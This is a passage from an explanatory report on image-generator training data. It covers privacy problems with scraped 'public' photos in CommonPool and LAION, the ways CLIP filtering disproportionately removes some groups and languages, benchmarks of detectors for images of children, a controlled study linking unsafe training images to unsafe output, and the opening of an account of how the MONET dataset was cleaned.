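The usual defense of scraping is that the pictures were already on the open web. According to CommonPool's documentation, LAION considered an ethics review unnecessary partly because its data was public. When Human Rights Watch reported the Brazilian photographs, LAION promised to remove them, but said that children and their guardians were responsible for taking such pictures off the internet, which it called the most effective protection.

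However, the person in a picture often isn't the one who made it public. Schools and hired photographers had posted some of the Australian photographs. One image came from a YouTube video that its owner had set to "unlisted" so it wouldn't appear in YouTube's search results. Hong's team traced a document with a social security number to a social media account in its owner's name, but CommonPool's copy came from a different site. That copy would have stayed online even if the owner had deleted the original.

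Public information can also be hard to find, and legal scholars call the protection this gives "practical obscurity". Human Rights Watch found no information about the two boys from Perth elsewhere on the internet. A dataset removes this protection by collecting scattered pictures in one place, with captions that a program can search. People also share things for particular purposes. The student at the queer event agreed to appear in a news story, which is different from agreeing to appear in a training set.

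The EU's General Data Protection Regulation covers personal data even if it is public, while California's law exempts "publicly available" information. When that exemption depends on the person having made the information public, a business needs a reasonable basis for believing that they did. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* argues that an automated scraper can't have such a basis, because nobody considers who posted each picture or why. A court could read the exemption more broadly.

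The defense that the material was already public is strongest for people who wanted strangers to see it. About 113,000 pairs in the sample mention celebrities, and some job seekers post their résumés so that any recruiter can find them. The defense is weakest for children and for documents that someone else copied or leaked.

Website owners can also withdraw access to their images later. In the audit, about 19% of failed downloads failed because the site refused access. One site that accounts for 0.4% of CommonPool, or about 50 million pairs, now shows a login page, although it may have had one all along. CommonPool's makers say they respect robots.txt, a file that lists which of a site's pages automated programs should not visit. The auditors found that the download tool ignores this file and follows only instructions attached to individual images.

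### Whom the CLIP filter removes

CommonPool's makers left CLIP filtering to the entrants but also tested it themselves. A model trained on the whole pool correctly classified 72.3% of the images in a standard ImageNet test. Training on only the 30% of pairs with the highest CLIP scores raised this to 76.4%. Adding a second filter, which kept images similar to ImageNet's, raised it to 79.2% with just 1.4 billion pairs. These results explain why developers like CLIP filtering but don't show whose pictures it discards.

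For *Who's in and who's out?*, Hong and her colleagues applied the 30% rule to the 12.8 million pairs in the smallest version of CommonPool. This meant a CLIP cut-off of 0.243 and left 3.84 million pairs. They then compared pass rates, the share of each group's pairs that the filter kept, using three kinds of evidence:

- words in the caption that name a gender, race, religion or sexual orientation
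- the apparent gender, age and race of people in the images
- the country and type of the website

The filter kept captions containing "gay", "lesbian", "bisexual", "transgender" or "homosexual" much less often than captions with other identity words. It kept 61% of captions with "woman" or "women", twice the average for all pairs.

The auditors estimated gender in about 11,000 single-face pictures using two methods. One was Rekognition. The other compared each face's CLIP embedding with those of 597 people in the Chicago Face Database, who had stated their own gender and race. This second method left out faces it couldn't classify with confidence.

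| Method | Images of men per 100 of women, before filtering | After filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Rekognition | 142 | 164 |
| Chicago Face Database | 126 | 139 |

The two methods agreed on 95.4% of the faces that both had labeled. Neither shows how people would describe themselves, and both use only two genders. Among people who looked younger than 20, girls were more common than boys and passed the filter more often. Among people who looked older, men were more common and passed more often, so the filter disproportionately removed older women and younger men.

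*Who's in and who's out?* uses the term "exclusion amplification" for when groups that are already rare in the data lose a larger share of their images. Language is the clearest example. English captions made up 35.5% of a sample of 100,000 pairs, and 48% of the English captions passed the filter. If the filter kept 30% of the sample overall, only about 20% of captions in other languages passed, and the English share rose to about 57%. Spanish, Dutch and French captions passed more often than those in most non-Western languages, and pairs from sites in Western countries passed more often than pairs from sites elsewhere. Among English captions alone, the gap between countries was smaller but didn't always disappear.

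The filter tended toward exclusion amplification for gender, age and language, but not for race. It removed images of people labeled Asian most often, followed by white, Latino and Black people. White people made up about two thirds of the faces before filtering, yet their images were removed more often than those of Latino and Black people. The labels are also less reliable for race. In a test, the labeling method was right for 90.6% of faces overall but only 65% of Latino women.

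### How a test of match comes to favor some people

OpenAI's safety filter for DALL-E 2 removed more images of women partly because it targeted sexual images. CLIP filtering checks only whether a caption fits its image, but CLIP learned to measure fit from English text. Suppose a photograph of a fish market has the caption "Woman selling fish at a market stall" and scores 0.30. With an accurate Thai translation of the caption, the same photograph might score 0.15 because CLIP processes Thai poorly, and the filter would discard the Thai pair.

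A caption also scores higher if it names something visible. CLIP can detect a woman in a picture, but a portrait rarely shows that someone is bisexual. This may partly explain the low pass rate for LGBTQ+ words, though the auditors didn't test it.

CLIP's stereotypes can affect the score too. Captions with the words "technology" or "career" passed the filter more often if they also mentioned men, and captions with "queen" or "girl" passed more often if they mentioned women. If CLIP associates technology with men, an accurate caption about a woman repairing a server may score slightly lower than the same caption about a man.

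Even an unbiased score would produce some differences in pass rates, because alt text varies between websites. Stock-photo sites had the highest pass rates by far, probably because they need precise descriptions to sell their pictures. A group that appears mostly in family blogs with vague captions would lose more images than one that appears in stock photographs. The auditors acknowledge that they can't separate this effect from bias in CLIP. Scoring the same photographs with captions that differ in only one word, or only in language, would help separate the two.

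The 30% rule makes these differences matter more because it keeps a fixed number of pairs. Each English pair that scores well displaces another pair, however accurate the other caption is. The organizers judged their filters mainly by how well the resulting models recognized objects, so losing pairs about older women or pairs with Thai captions counted against a filter only if it made that recognition worse.

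LAION also used CLIP filtering, so LAION-5B probably has some of the same imbalances. The auditors extend their finding on language to its non-English part, but LAION scored those captions with a multilingual version of CLIP, which should have reduced the gap. DataComp's entrants could go further by keeping the best 30% of pairs within each language, so that Thai captions are ranked only against other Thai captions. They would still need a scoring model that works in Thai to separate the good captions from the bad.

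## A benchmark of filters for finding images of children

Image models can combine concepts they learned separately, so a model trained on adult sexual content and ordinary pictures of children may be able to generate CSAM even if its developer removed every abuse image from the data. Child-safety organizations therefore recommend a wider filter that also removes legal pictures. How well this filter can work depends on how reliably software finds children in images, which researchers measured in 2025.

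### Keeping children and sexual content apart

Thorn's *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024) recommends that developers of open models make "best efforts" to keep images of children out of training data that contains adult sexual content. Thorn wrote the guide with several AI companies and All Tech Is Human, an organization that works on technology's effects on society. Thorn notes that researchers are still working out when and how models combine what they have learned.

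US law defines CSAM as a depiction of sexually explicit conduct involving someone under 18, so a developer can keep the two from being combined in training data by removing either sexual content or images of children. Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, studied the removal of children, because "child" is easier to define than "sexually explicit conduct". Children may still be harder to detect, because a picture often doesn't show whether someone is under 18. Metaphysic, a company that makes AI-generated video for film studios, separates the two kinds of content in its data. Portnoff and Simpson (2025), in *Safety by Design*, report that Metaphysic's software for detecting sexual content is about 95% accurate, by the company's own account, and that its tools for estimating age generally do worse.

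A developer could also remove all images of people from the training data. OpenAI did this for a version of GLIDE, but its researchers could not get that model to draw people, and few users would want a model with that limitation.

In April 2024 ten companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Google, pledged to follow principles from Thorn and All Tech Is Human. The pledge is weaker than the guide's recommendation. In the text published by Meta (2024), the companies commit to "addressing the risk" of having images of children alongside adult sexual content in the data, and Meta adds that it will apply the principles "as appropriate". The summary from OpenAI (2024) covers removing and reporting abuse material but doesn't mention this combination. Stability AI did promise to separate images of children from adult sexual content.

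A year later, the entries for OpenAI, Google and Meta in Portnoff and Simpson's progress report described removing CSAM from training data but did not mention separation. The companies may do more than they reported, since a developer that filters out most adult sexual content has already done much of the separation. But Thorn's *Safety by Design* (2025), which summarizes the same year, states that more companies need a way to deal with composition.

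### How the researchers tested detectors

Creţu and colleagues tested more than 20 detection methods on two sets of hand-labeled image-caption pairs. The larger set comes from CC3M, Google's dataset of strictly filtered alt text. Kireev, Meier and colleagues (2025) explain how they made it in *A Manually Annotated Image-Caption Dataset for Detecting Children in the Wild*. They downloaded the 2.27 million CC3M images that were still online, used software to select the 951,217 that showed people, and drew 10,000 of these at random. Two of the researchers then labeled each image by whether it showed anyone who appeared to be under 18, including in drawings, as statues or with only part of the body visible. They found a child in 1,675 images and none in 8,262, and could not agree on 63.

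For the smaller set, Creţu and colleagues used the same method to label 2,000 pairs from LAION-Face, the part of LAION-400M in which software had detected a human face. They found children in 237 of the pairs.

These are the results of the detector with the highest recall in each category:

| What the detector uses | Recall, CC3M | False positive rate, CC3M | Recall, LAION-Face | False positive rate, LAION-Face |
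|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caption only | 58.8% | 5.9% | 67.5% | 7.0% |
| Image only | 87.9% | 10.9% | 86.1% | 7.1% |
| Both | 93.9% | 35.0% | 92.4% | 13.3% |

The best caption-based detector was DeepSeek-V3, a language model that judged from the caption whether the image probably showed a child. The best image detector on CC3M was LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures. On LAION-Face, it was Amazon's Rekognition, which estimates the age of each face it finds.

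The best combined detector for CC3M gives LLaVA both the image and the caption, and also flags any pair whose caption contains one of 556 terms for children. This list probably causes most of the false alarms, because the program matches terms inside longer words, such as "brat" in "celebration".

Caetano and colleagues reported a recall of 99.0% for a similar question-answering model, but on an easier test. They did not count drawings of children, and they used only pictures of children that had captions containing words such as "children" or "family". A recall figure therefore means little unless the developer also explains what counted as a child and where the test images came from.

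### Why captions help

Filters that use only captions miss many images of children. In the CC3M sample, searching captions for "child" and "children" found only 10.6% of the images that showed a child, and searching for a list of 211 terms found 39.5%. A language model does better, but it can't detect a child that the caption doesn't mention. For example, one photograph that includes a child has a caption about a humpback whale on a beach.

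A caption is most useful when the picture hides the face. A program that looks for faces may miss a toddler photographed from behind, but the word "toddler" in the caption gives the answer. Kireev and colleagues measured this with Rekognition and a simpler set of instructions for DeepSeek-V3:

| Which program detected the child | Share of child images |
|---|---|
| Both | 34.7% |
| Only Rekognition, from the image | 29.4% |
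| Only DeepSeek-V3, from the caption | 11.2% |
| Neither | 24.7% |

Adding the caption reader raised recall from 64.1% to 75.3%. If the two programs had missed images independently, together they would have found about 81%. Some pictures are apparently hard for both, perhaps because a small figure in the background is difficult to detect and unlikely to be mentioned in the caption.

### What the detectors miss

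Rekognition first looks for a face and then estimates its age, so it can't flag a child whose face it doesn't find. In Kireev and colleagues' test, it found no face in 15.5% of the images of children. Some of the faces it missed were turned away or very small, and others were drawn. Even the loosest age threshold could therefore catch only 84.5% of the images of children, and at that setting Rekognition also flagged 72.1% of the images without a child.

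Drawings are difficult for age estimators even when the face is visible, because these programs usually learn from photographs of real people. Kireev and colleagues cite a study in which age estimators did worse on children's book illustrations than on photographs. Leaving drawings out of the count would make the results look better, but a text-to-image model can also learn what a child looks like from drawings.

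Unclear ages cause a different kind of error. Rekognition estimates age as a range, such as 16 to 24, so the developer has to decide which ranges to flag. Flagging everyone whose range starts below 18 gave a recall of 64.1% and a false positive rate of 5.1%. Flagging only people whose range has a midpoint below 18 lowered recall to 61.0% and the false positive rate to 2.5%. No rule can determine the age of someone who could be 17 or 19, and the two human labelers did not always agree either.

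LLaVA did better than Rekognition on CC3M, probably because it uses the whole image. Rekognition did slightly better on LAION-Face, where every image has a detectable face.

### Time and money

The detector with the highest recall on LAION-Face combines Rekognition and DeepSeek-V3. It takes 7.5 seconds per pair, nearly all of it for DeepSeek. Both programs charge fees, and Creţu and colleagues estimated that checking all 34.3 million pairs would cost $23,400. Checking them one at a time would take about eight years at that speed, although the paper's estimate is 11,920 days, four times as long. The researchers instead used the LLaVA filter from CC3M, which took nine days on eight high-end processors. Its recall on LAION-Face was 87.3%, about five points lower than the combined detector's.

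They estimate that filtering a dataset of two billion pairs would take 10 to 476 years if a program handles one pair after another. A developer could shorten the lower figure by running LLaVA on many processors at once. At the speed of the LAION-Face run, two billion pairs would take about 100,000 hours of processor time, or a little over eight days on 500 processors. Stability AI used about twice as much processor time to train Stable Diffusion 2.0. A large company could afford this filtering, but a volunteer group like LAION probably could not.

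### How many images remain

The number of child images that a filter leaves in a dataset depends on three quantities:

images left = N × p × (1 − r)

Here N is the number of images in the dataset, p is the share that show a child, and r is the filter's recall. In CC3M, 41.9% of the images show people and 16.9% of those show a child, so p is about 7.1%. With a recall of 93.9%, the filter leaves

2,267,817 × 0.419 × 0.169 × (1 − 0.939) ≈ 9,800

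In LAION-Face, 11.9% of the images show a child. With a recall of 87.3%, the filter leaves

34,325,695 × 0.119 × (1 − 0.873) ≈ 518,800

Creţu and colleagues give 518,776, calculated from unrounded rates. The estimate is imprecise because the filter missed only 30 of the 237 child images in the labeled sample (a recall of 87.3%). With so few misses, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 350,000 to 740,000.

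Image generators often train on much larger datasets. If 7% of two billion images show a child, the dataset has 140 million such images, and even a much better filter than any in the benchmark would leave a large number of them:

| Recall | Child images left among two billion |
|---|---|
| 93.9% | 8.5 million |
| 99% | 1.4 million |
| 99.9% | 140,000 |

A filter would need a recall above 99.999% to leave fewer than 1,000 images of children in the dataset. One person checking the whole dataset by hand, at one second per image during working hours, would need about 267 years.

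These totals probably overstate how much a model can learn from the remaining images, since a model learns little about drawing children from a distant figure in a crowd. The filter also reduced the share of CC3M images showing children from about one in 14 to one in 170. Creţu and colleagues suggest studying which pictures contribute most to a model's abilities and improving detection of those. A filter might then prevent some misuse without finding every child. But they expect the problem to be worse with a larger dataset at the same recall, because more pictures of children remain and the model generalizes better from them.

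### Side effects on harmless pictures

The filter discarded 27.2% of CC3M, although only about 7% of the images show a child, so roughly three quarters of the discarded images showed no children. OpenAI's filter for DALL-E 2 removed about 5% of the data. Thorn had warned that cleaning data too thoroughly could weaken a model's other abilities.

To test this, Creţu and colleagues trained image generators on the filtered and unfiltered versions of both datasets. They gave each model the harmless prompts "playground", "woman" and "mother" 50 times each, and had people rate the pictures. A standard measure of overall image quality showed few significant changes, but the ratings showed changes in particular subjects.

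The filtered LAION-Face model was worse at drawing playgrounds, while the filtered CC3M model was not. The researchers think the difference comes from what each dataset contains. LAION-Face has only pictures with faces, and most people at playgrounds are children, so the filter probably removed most of its playground pictures. About 58% of CC3M's images show no people, which presumably left enough pictures of empty playgrounds for the model to learn from.

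Filtering did not make it harder to get a picture of a mother, and in some cases made it easier, perhaps because fewer of the remaining pictures of mothers also showed children. But the mothers looked older after filtering in both datasets. The filtered LAION-Face model also drew women and mothers more often as paintings or in other artistic styles.

The researchers then tried filters with fewer false alarms. On LAION-Face, the mothers no longer looked significantly older and the women were no longer more stylized, which suggests that the first filter had wrongly removed many young-looking adults. But on CC3M, the more precise filter led to fewer recognizable playgrounds and more stylized mothers, side effects that the first filter had not caused. With only 50 pictures per prompt, chance may explain some of these differences, so the safest conclusion is that side effects are likely but hard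 to predict.

A larger dataset would probably restore a model's ability to draw playgrounds, since more pictures of them would survive the filter, but it would not correct the proportions. If a filter removes pictures of young mothers more often than pictures of older ones, older mothers will be overrepresented in the remaining data however large the dataset is, much as OpenAI's filter left too few women.

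### A harmless stand-in for abuse images

Creţu and colleagues also tested whether filtering would prevent misuse. They could not legally or ethically generate CSAM, so they used a harmless combination of concepts, a child wearing glasses, as a stand-in. They concluded that filtering images of children out of the training data offers limited protection for closed models and none for open-weight models, which users can train further.

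The researchers chose glasses because they also change a person's appearance, but the researchers acknowledge that CSAM is more complex. Their test covers only pictures with faces, and any visible bodies are clothed. A model that can put glasses on a child may not be able to produce CSAM, so the test may understate how well filtering works.

Using glasses as a stand-in also ignores the fact that many developers remove sexual images from their training data. No developer tries to remove glasses, which are common in ordinary photographs. A model trained on few images of children and little sexual content has less of both to combine, and the study did not test that case.

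The scale of the experiments could bias the result the other way. The largest dataset in the study had 34 million images, while commercial generators can learn from billions, including many more images of children that a filter misses. The study also tested filtering on its own, so it did not measure how much a filter adds to the checks on prompts and finished pictures that companies running closed models usually use.

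## A controlled experiment on unsafe images in training data

Creţu and colleagues tested the effect of removing one kind of picture from the training data. Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026), in *No Safe Dose*, instead varied the overall share of unsafe pictures, including violent, sexual and hateful ones, and found that models trained on a higher share produced unsafe pictures more often. But even a model trained without any flagged images produced unsafe pictures for about one in six test prompts, most of which asked for them.

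### Why comparing released models isn't enough

Friedrich and colleagues also tested released models, from Stable Diffusion 1.5 in 2022 to models from 2026, and found that newer ones generally produced unsafe images more often. This doesn't establish that their training data was worse, because most developers keep their data private and the models differ in size, design and text encoder. Newer models' images are also more realistic, so a classifier may recognize more of them as unsafe even if the data has become cleaner.

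Researchers can isolate the effect of the training data only by training models that are otherwise identical. OpenAI had done this with two copies of GLIDE, but it tested only one filter and published no figures.

### How the experiment worked

The team used PRX, an image generator with 1.2 billion parameters that learns to turn noise into pictures, much as a diffusion model does. A separate text encoder, T5-Gemma, processes the prompts and stays unchanged during training. Each training run had 100,000 steps of 256 images and took roughly 120 hours of processor time, short enough that the team could repeat it many times.

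The training images came from three public collections of AI-generated pictures. Most were made with FLUX, an image generator from Black Forest Labs. The study's lead author, Felix Friedrich, works for that company, which also provided computing power.

To find the unsafe images, the team used LlavaGuard, a classifier that some of the same researchers had built. Helff, Friedrich and colleagues (2024), in *LlavaGuard*, describe how it compares an image with a written policy and returns a verdict, a category and a reason. Its nine categories are hate, violence, sexual content, nudity, criminal planning, weapons and drugs, self-harm, animal cruelty, and disasters. LlavaGuard flagged 96,000 of the 7.94 million images, a contamination rate of 1.21%:

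contamination rate = flagged images / all images in the training set

The researchers lowered the share of flagged images to 0% by removing them, and raised it to 5% and 9.6% by repeating them. They also made smaller sets of 1 million and 100,000 images.

Each finished model then generated pictures from 10,000 prompts, 1,000 of them harmless and 9,000 meant to elicit unsafe images, with 1,000 for each unsafe category. Many prompts came from sites such as Civitai, so they partly reflect real requests. The team classified the pictures with LlavaGuard and repeated the evaluation with three other classifiers: Meta's LlamaGuard 3, Google's ShieldGemma 2 and Stable Diffusion's Safety Checker.

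### How unsafe output rose with contamination

These are the results according to LlavaGuard:

| Training images | Contamination rate | Flagged images | Unsafe output |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 8 million | 0% | 0 | 16.6% |
| About 8 million | 1.2% | 96,000 | 20.6% |
| About 8 million | 5% | 412,000 | 25.5% |
| About 8 million | 9.6% | 829,000 | 26.4% |
| 1 million | 1.2% | 12,000 | 21.5% |
| 1 million | 9.6% | 96,000 | 26.2% |
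| 100,000 | 1.2% | 1,200 | 23.5% |

The other classifiers gave different absolute figures, from 9.2% to 19.3% for the 0% model, but all showed unsafe output rising as contamination went from 0% to 1.2% to 5%. Their agreement is useful because LlavaGuard both filtered the data and judged the results. If it can't recognize some kind of unsafe picture, it will miss that kind at both steps.

Repeated runs also support the result. When the team retrained the models from two different random starting points, the 0% model scored 15.6% both times, and the 1.2% model scored 20.0% and 19.7%. An earlier set of repeats varied more, from 11.4% to 20.1% for the 0% model and from 20.6% to 22.9% for the 1.2% model. Those ranges are only a rough guide, because the first row and first column of the published table contain the same five numbers, which looks like a copying error.

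The increase came entirely from prompts meant to elicit unsafe images, where unsafe output rose from 18.3% with no contamination to 29.2% with 9.6% contamination. On harmless prompts it stayed at about 1% for every model, and the 9.6% model had the lowest rate, with 5 unsafe images in 1,000. Friedrich and colleagues conclude that people who use a model for ordinary purposes won't notice contamination. However, each model was tested on only 1,000 harmless prompts, which could be too few to detect a small increase that would affect many people in a widely used product.

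Unsafe output rose quickly at first and then leveled off. The team fitted a curve to the results, where p is the contamination rate in percent:

unsafe output (%) = 16.6 + 10.6 × p^1.16 / (1.2^1.16 + p^1.16)

At p = 1.2 the fraction is one half, so the curve gives 16.6 + 5.3 = 21.9%. At p = 5 it gives 25.5%, and it never exceeds 27.2%. If the curve is right, halving contamination from 10% to 5% achieves little, and most of the benefit comes from removing the last few percent. But the team fitted the curve to only four contamination rates, none above 9.6%. A model trained mostly on pornography would probably exceed 27.2%.

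### Proportion or number?

Two models in the table trained on the same 96,000 flagged images. When these were mixed with about 8 million others, 20.6% of the model's output was unsafe. In a set of 1 million, the figure was 26.2%, almost the same as for the larger set with 9.6% contamination. Cutting the dataset from 8 million to 1 million images while keeping the share of flagged images at 1.2% made no statistically significant difference. Friedrich and colleagues conclude that the proportion of unsafe images matters, not their number. The model trained on only 100,000 images did worse, perhaps because it had too little variety to learn from.

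The fixed length of training helps explain this. According to anonym371's *Dose-Response C1 (8M-0%) (Seed 789)*, the team's model card for one of the runs, training used about 25.6 million images, counting repeats. A model that draws these from 8 million images trains on each one about three times, while a model with 1 million trains on each about 26 times. Counting repeats, the first model therefore trained on about 310,000 flagged images and the second on about 2.5 million. The comparison rules out the number of different unsafe images as the main cause, but it can't separate the effect of their proportion from the effect of how often the model trains on them.

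The team acknowledges this and tried to separate the effect of proportion from that of repetition with another run. They trained a model on data with 0.6% contamination for twice as long, so that it saw about as many flagged images as the 1.2% model had. The model's unsafe output stayed close to 18.4% throughout the extra training, below the 1.2% model's 20%. This suggests that proportion matters more than repetition, but the difference is small and the team did this only once.

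The finding means that a filter with a given recall should work about as well on 8 million images as on 1 million. Creţu and colleagues had expected a filter to be less protective on a larger dataset. Neither study tested datasets of billions of images. Friedrich and colleagues also tested only one type of model, although tripling its size to 3.6 billion parameters hardly changed the results.

### Did filtering make the pictures worse?

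The team found no measurable loss of quality. It generated 30,000 pictures from captions in MS-COCO, a dataset of hand-captioned photographs. It then compared them with the real photographs using FID, a measure of how much two sets of images differ (lower is better). The 0% model scored 28.1 and the 1.2% model 27.9. The two models also scored nearly the same on how well their pictures matched the captions.

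The filter had discarded only 1.2% of the images, so this result is good news for developers who want to remove a small share of their data. But in *Pristine Models*, Sundara Rajan, Singh and colleagues (2026) removed about 38% of Google's CC12M dataset to get rid of 11 categories, including weapons, copyrighted characters and children. Their model's score on a test of following detailed prompts fell from 84.2 to 79.3. A picture of a gun can also teach a model about light and shadow, so discarding many such pictures removes useful training data.

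They propose that developers keep the restricted images, train a separate part of the model on the restricted concepts, and remove that part before release. This brought the score back to 82.3. However, when asked for a restricted concept, the model drew it 1.63% of the time, compared with 0.11% after filtering and 29.06% without any safeguard.

### Why nudity responded more than hate or self-harm

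The effect of contamination differed between categories. The last two columns show how many of every 10,000 pictures LlavaGuard assigned to each category:

| Category | Share of flagged training images | Unsafe pictures at 0% | Unsafe pictures at 9.6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 27.9% | 271 | 507 |
| Violence | 14.3% | 498 | 711 |
| Sexual content | 13.7% | 239 | 388 |
| Weapons and drugs | 37.5% | 292 | 368 |
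| Hate | 3.2% | 57 | 121 |
| Self-harm | 0.2% | 23 | 60 |

Friedrich and colleagues explain the difference by what a model has to learn. To draw a naked body, it has to learn what one looks like, which pictures of naked bodies teach directly. Whether a picture is hateful often depends on context. For example, a model could learn to draw a crowd laughing at a man on the ground from harmless photographs of crowds, laughter and men. A model trained without hateful pictures can therefore still learn most of what it needs to draw one.

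This explanation is plausible, but part of the difference may come from how few images of self-harm and hate there were to remove. Only about 200 of the original training images were flagged for self-harm, so removing them could hardly have had a large effect. When contamination rose from 0% to 1.2%, the number of pictures with nudity rose from 271 to 454, while hate and self-harm fell slightly. At the higher rates, the team repeated flagged images in equal numbers per category, which greatly increased the share of rare categories. Hate and self-harm then at least doubled from their low starting points, so they seem to become more common when the training data contains enough examples.

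Images of weapons made up more than a third of the flagged training images but accounted for little of the increase. A developer therefore can't tell which category to filter first just by counting the images in each.

### The claim of a 17-fold amplification

When 1.2% of the training images were flagged as unsafe, 20.6% of the model's outputs were unsafe. Friedrich and colleagues divide 20.6 by 1.2 and call the result a "17-fold amplification". This is misleading because the model trained without any flagged images already produced 16.6% unsafe outputs. The flagged images added only 4 percentage points, about a fifth of the total. The same calculation would give infinite amplification with 0% flagged images and less than threefold with 9.6%.

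The figure also depends on the choice of prompts, 90% of which were meant to elicit unsafe images. If all the prompts had been harmless, 0.9% of the same model's images would have been unsafe, which is lower than the contamination rate. If half had been harmless, the share would have been about 12%, a tenfold "amplification". The 4-point increase is a better measure of the contaminated data's effect in this test.

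### What remains at 0%

In the first version of the study, from May 2026, Friedrich and colleagues blamed the remaining unsafe output on the text encoder, which had learned from web text before the experiment began. They revised this explanation after running more tests, which they added to a version published that November. All of these models trained on data from which the stated filter had removed everything it flagged:

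| Filter and data | Training images | Unsafe output |
|---|---|---|
| LlavaGuard | 7.85 million | 16.6% |
| All four classifiers | 6.69 million | 13.6% |
| LlavaGuard, smaller set | 769,000 | 15.3% |
| All four classifiers, smaller set | 769,000 | 13.8% |
| LlavaGuard, real photographs | 1.49 million | 23.1% |
| LlavaGuard, with a safety-trained text encoder | 7.85 million | 9.6% |

One possible explanation is that LlavaGuard missed some unsafe images. At least two of the other three classifiers flagged 1.0% of the images it had passed. The team therefore trained a model only on images that all four classifiers rated safe, and unsafe output fell from 16.6% to 13.6%. Missed images can't explain most of the remaining 13.6%, but they may explain the 3-point drop, since training on 1.2% unsafe images had added 4 points in the main experiment. The drop could also be partly due to chance, given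 how much the 0% model's results varied between runs.

The AI-generated training images might also have caused the unsafe output, so the team trained a model on real photographs from the web. Its unsafe output was higher, at 23.1%, which rules out synthetic images as the sole cause. The reason for the increase is unclear. Only LlavaGuard had filtered these photographs, and using all four classifiers would have removed about another 5% of them. Nobody has tested whether removing them would have lowered the 23.1% figure.

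### How much the text encoder contributes

SafeCLIP is a version of CLIP trained further to suppress unsafe meanings. At 0% contamination, replacing the T5-Gemma encoder with SafeCLIP lowered unsafe output from 16.6% to 9.6%. Ordinary CLIP gave 14.7%, so about 5 of the 7 percentage points came from the safety training and the rest from the change to CLIP. Filtering the data reduced unsafe output by 3.4 to 4.1 points with all three encoders, so a developer can benefit from both filtering the data and using a safety-trained encoder.

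This test doesn't show where the ability to draw unsafe pictures comes from, because an encoder that suppresses the meaning of "naked" passes on a tamer version of the prompt. The image model may never receive the original request, and it might still be able to draw the picture with a different encoder.

The team also looked for a single unsafe direction in T5-Gemma's embeddings. They averaged the embeddings of 400 unsafe prompts, subtracted the average for 400 safe ones, and removed the resulting direction from the encoder's output. This did not reduce the share of unsafe outputs, which was 15.6% before and 16.8% after.

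This is weak evidence that the encoder isn't responsible. Park, Lee and Shim (2026), in *Keep It CALM*, found that unsafe meanings have no compact shared direction in the text encoders they studied. By their measure, terms for a single category, such as violence, spread over about 22 directions, and terms for seven categories together spread over about 187, so removing one direction would leave most of these meanings in place.

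### Does the model combine safe parts?

Friedrich and colleagues now think the remaining unsafe output is evidence that the image model can combine things it learned from safe pictures into unsafe ones. Child-safety organizations also worry about this ability. For example, a model that has learned to draw a kitchen knife, a frightened face and red paint has learned most of the elements of a violent scene.

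The team reached this conclusion mainly by ruling out other explanations. Missed images, synthetic data and a single direction in the encoder don't account for most of the unsafe output, so composition seems likely. But the team didn't test composition directly, which it could have done by removing one ingredient, such as all pictures of blood, and checking whether violent output fell while the other categories stayed the same.

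The results of Sundara Rajan and colleagues fit this idea. After they removed all images from their restricted categories, their model drew a requested restricted concept only 0.11% of the time. Many of these concepts were specific, such as Batman or the Mona Lisa, and are hard for a model to assemble from other training images. LlavaGuard's categories are much broader, and a model can produce an image that counts as violent in many ways. But the two studies used different data and judges, so the comparison is only suggestive.

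Two other explanations could account for part of the remaining output. One is that LlavaGuard's policy doesn't forbid everything in a category. Helff and colleagues wrote detailed guidelines partly so that LlavaGuard wouldn't reject all nudity, which can have educational or medical uses. A training set with "0%" contamination may therefore still include some naked bodies, and a model could learn to draw nudity from those without combining anything.

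The other is that LlavaGuard sometimes flags badly drawn pictures. A quarter of the way through training, two 0% models scored 33.5% and 28.8%, about twice their final scores. Their pictures were presumably still crude, and a distorted body can look like an injured one. In a later test, the team noticed that image defects could trigger the classifier. This can't be common with harmless prompts, since only about 1% of those pictures were flagged, but it may inflate the figures for violent prompts. Having people check a sample of the flagged pictures would show by how much.

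The 0% model could produce a safe picture on one run of a prompt and an unsafe one on another. The team ran 256 prompts 16 times each. For 57% of the prompts, none of the 16 pictures was unsafe, for 2% all of them were, and the remaining prompts, about 40%, produced a mix. The rate of 16.6% per picture therefore understates the chance that a user who keeps retrying a prompt will get an unsafe picture.

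### Further training on safe images

Developers usually train a finished model further on a small set of attractive pictures to improve its style. Friedrich and colleagues did this with about 3,100 images from a dataset called Alchemist, all of which the four classifiers had judged safe. Unsafe output nevertheless rose in every model:

| Contamination rate of the original data | Before | After | Increase (points) |
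|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% | 25.3% | 8.7 |
| 1.2% | 20.6% | 26.6% | 6.0 |
| 5% | 25.5% | 29.9% | 4.4 |
| 9.6% | 26.4% | 32.2% | 5.8 |

The 0% model remained the safest, but after the extra training it was about as unsafe as the 5% model had been before. At natural contamination levels, most of the benefit of filtering disappeared, with the gap between the 0% and 1.2% models shrinking from 4 points to 1.3. In a shorter version of the test, the rate of unsafe outputs from the model with the SafeCLIP encoder rose from 9.2% to 18.6%, though it was still safer than the model with T5-Gemma.

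Safe pictures can't have taught the models what unsafe ones look like. The researchers suggest that the extra training made the models more capable and realistic, so they drew more convincing versions of what the prompts asked for. Defects in the pictures may also have contributed. In the original test, the models saw each of the 3,100 training pictures about 1,600 times, and when the team repeated this training with the SafeCLIP model, its output developed defects that LlavaGuard flagged. But a much shorter run of 1,000 steps raised the T5-Gemma model's unsafe output by the same 8.7 points, so overtraining is unlikely to be the main cause.

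### Why the results don't extend to illegal images

In this experiment, "unsafe" means flagged by the classifiers, which often disagree. On a sample of training images, Friedrich and colleagues found that the other three classifiers agreed with LlavaGuard only 62% to 70% of the time. None of the categories corresponds to a legal definition. The team did not train or test its models on CSAM or other illegal material.

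The experiment also didn't test contamination rates nearly as low as those researchers have found for CSAM. The lowest rate above zero was 0.6%, or one image in 167, while Thiel found one suspected abuse image per 1.8 million pairs in LAION-5B. The results therefore can't show whether so few images have a measurable effect, although the title *No Safe Dose* suggests that any amount of unsafe data makes a model less safe.

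## MONET: how a 2026 dataset was cleaned

MONET is an open dataset of 103.8 million image-caption pairs. Jasper Research, the research group of a company that sells AI marketing software, released it in May 2026. The team tried to remove the last few percent of unsafe images, where Friedrich and colleagues' results suggest that filtering helps most, and published how many images each cleaning step removed.

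### From 2.9 billion pairs to 103.8 million

The team downloaded no new web pages. It combined six existing datasets and added pictures from three image generators:

| Source | Origin of the images | Before cleaning | In MONET |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-5B, English part | Common Crawl | 2.1 billion | 46.3 million |
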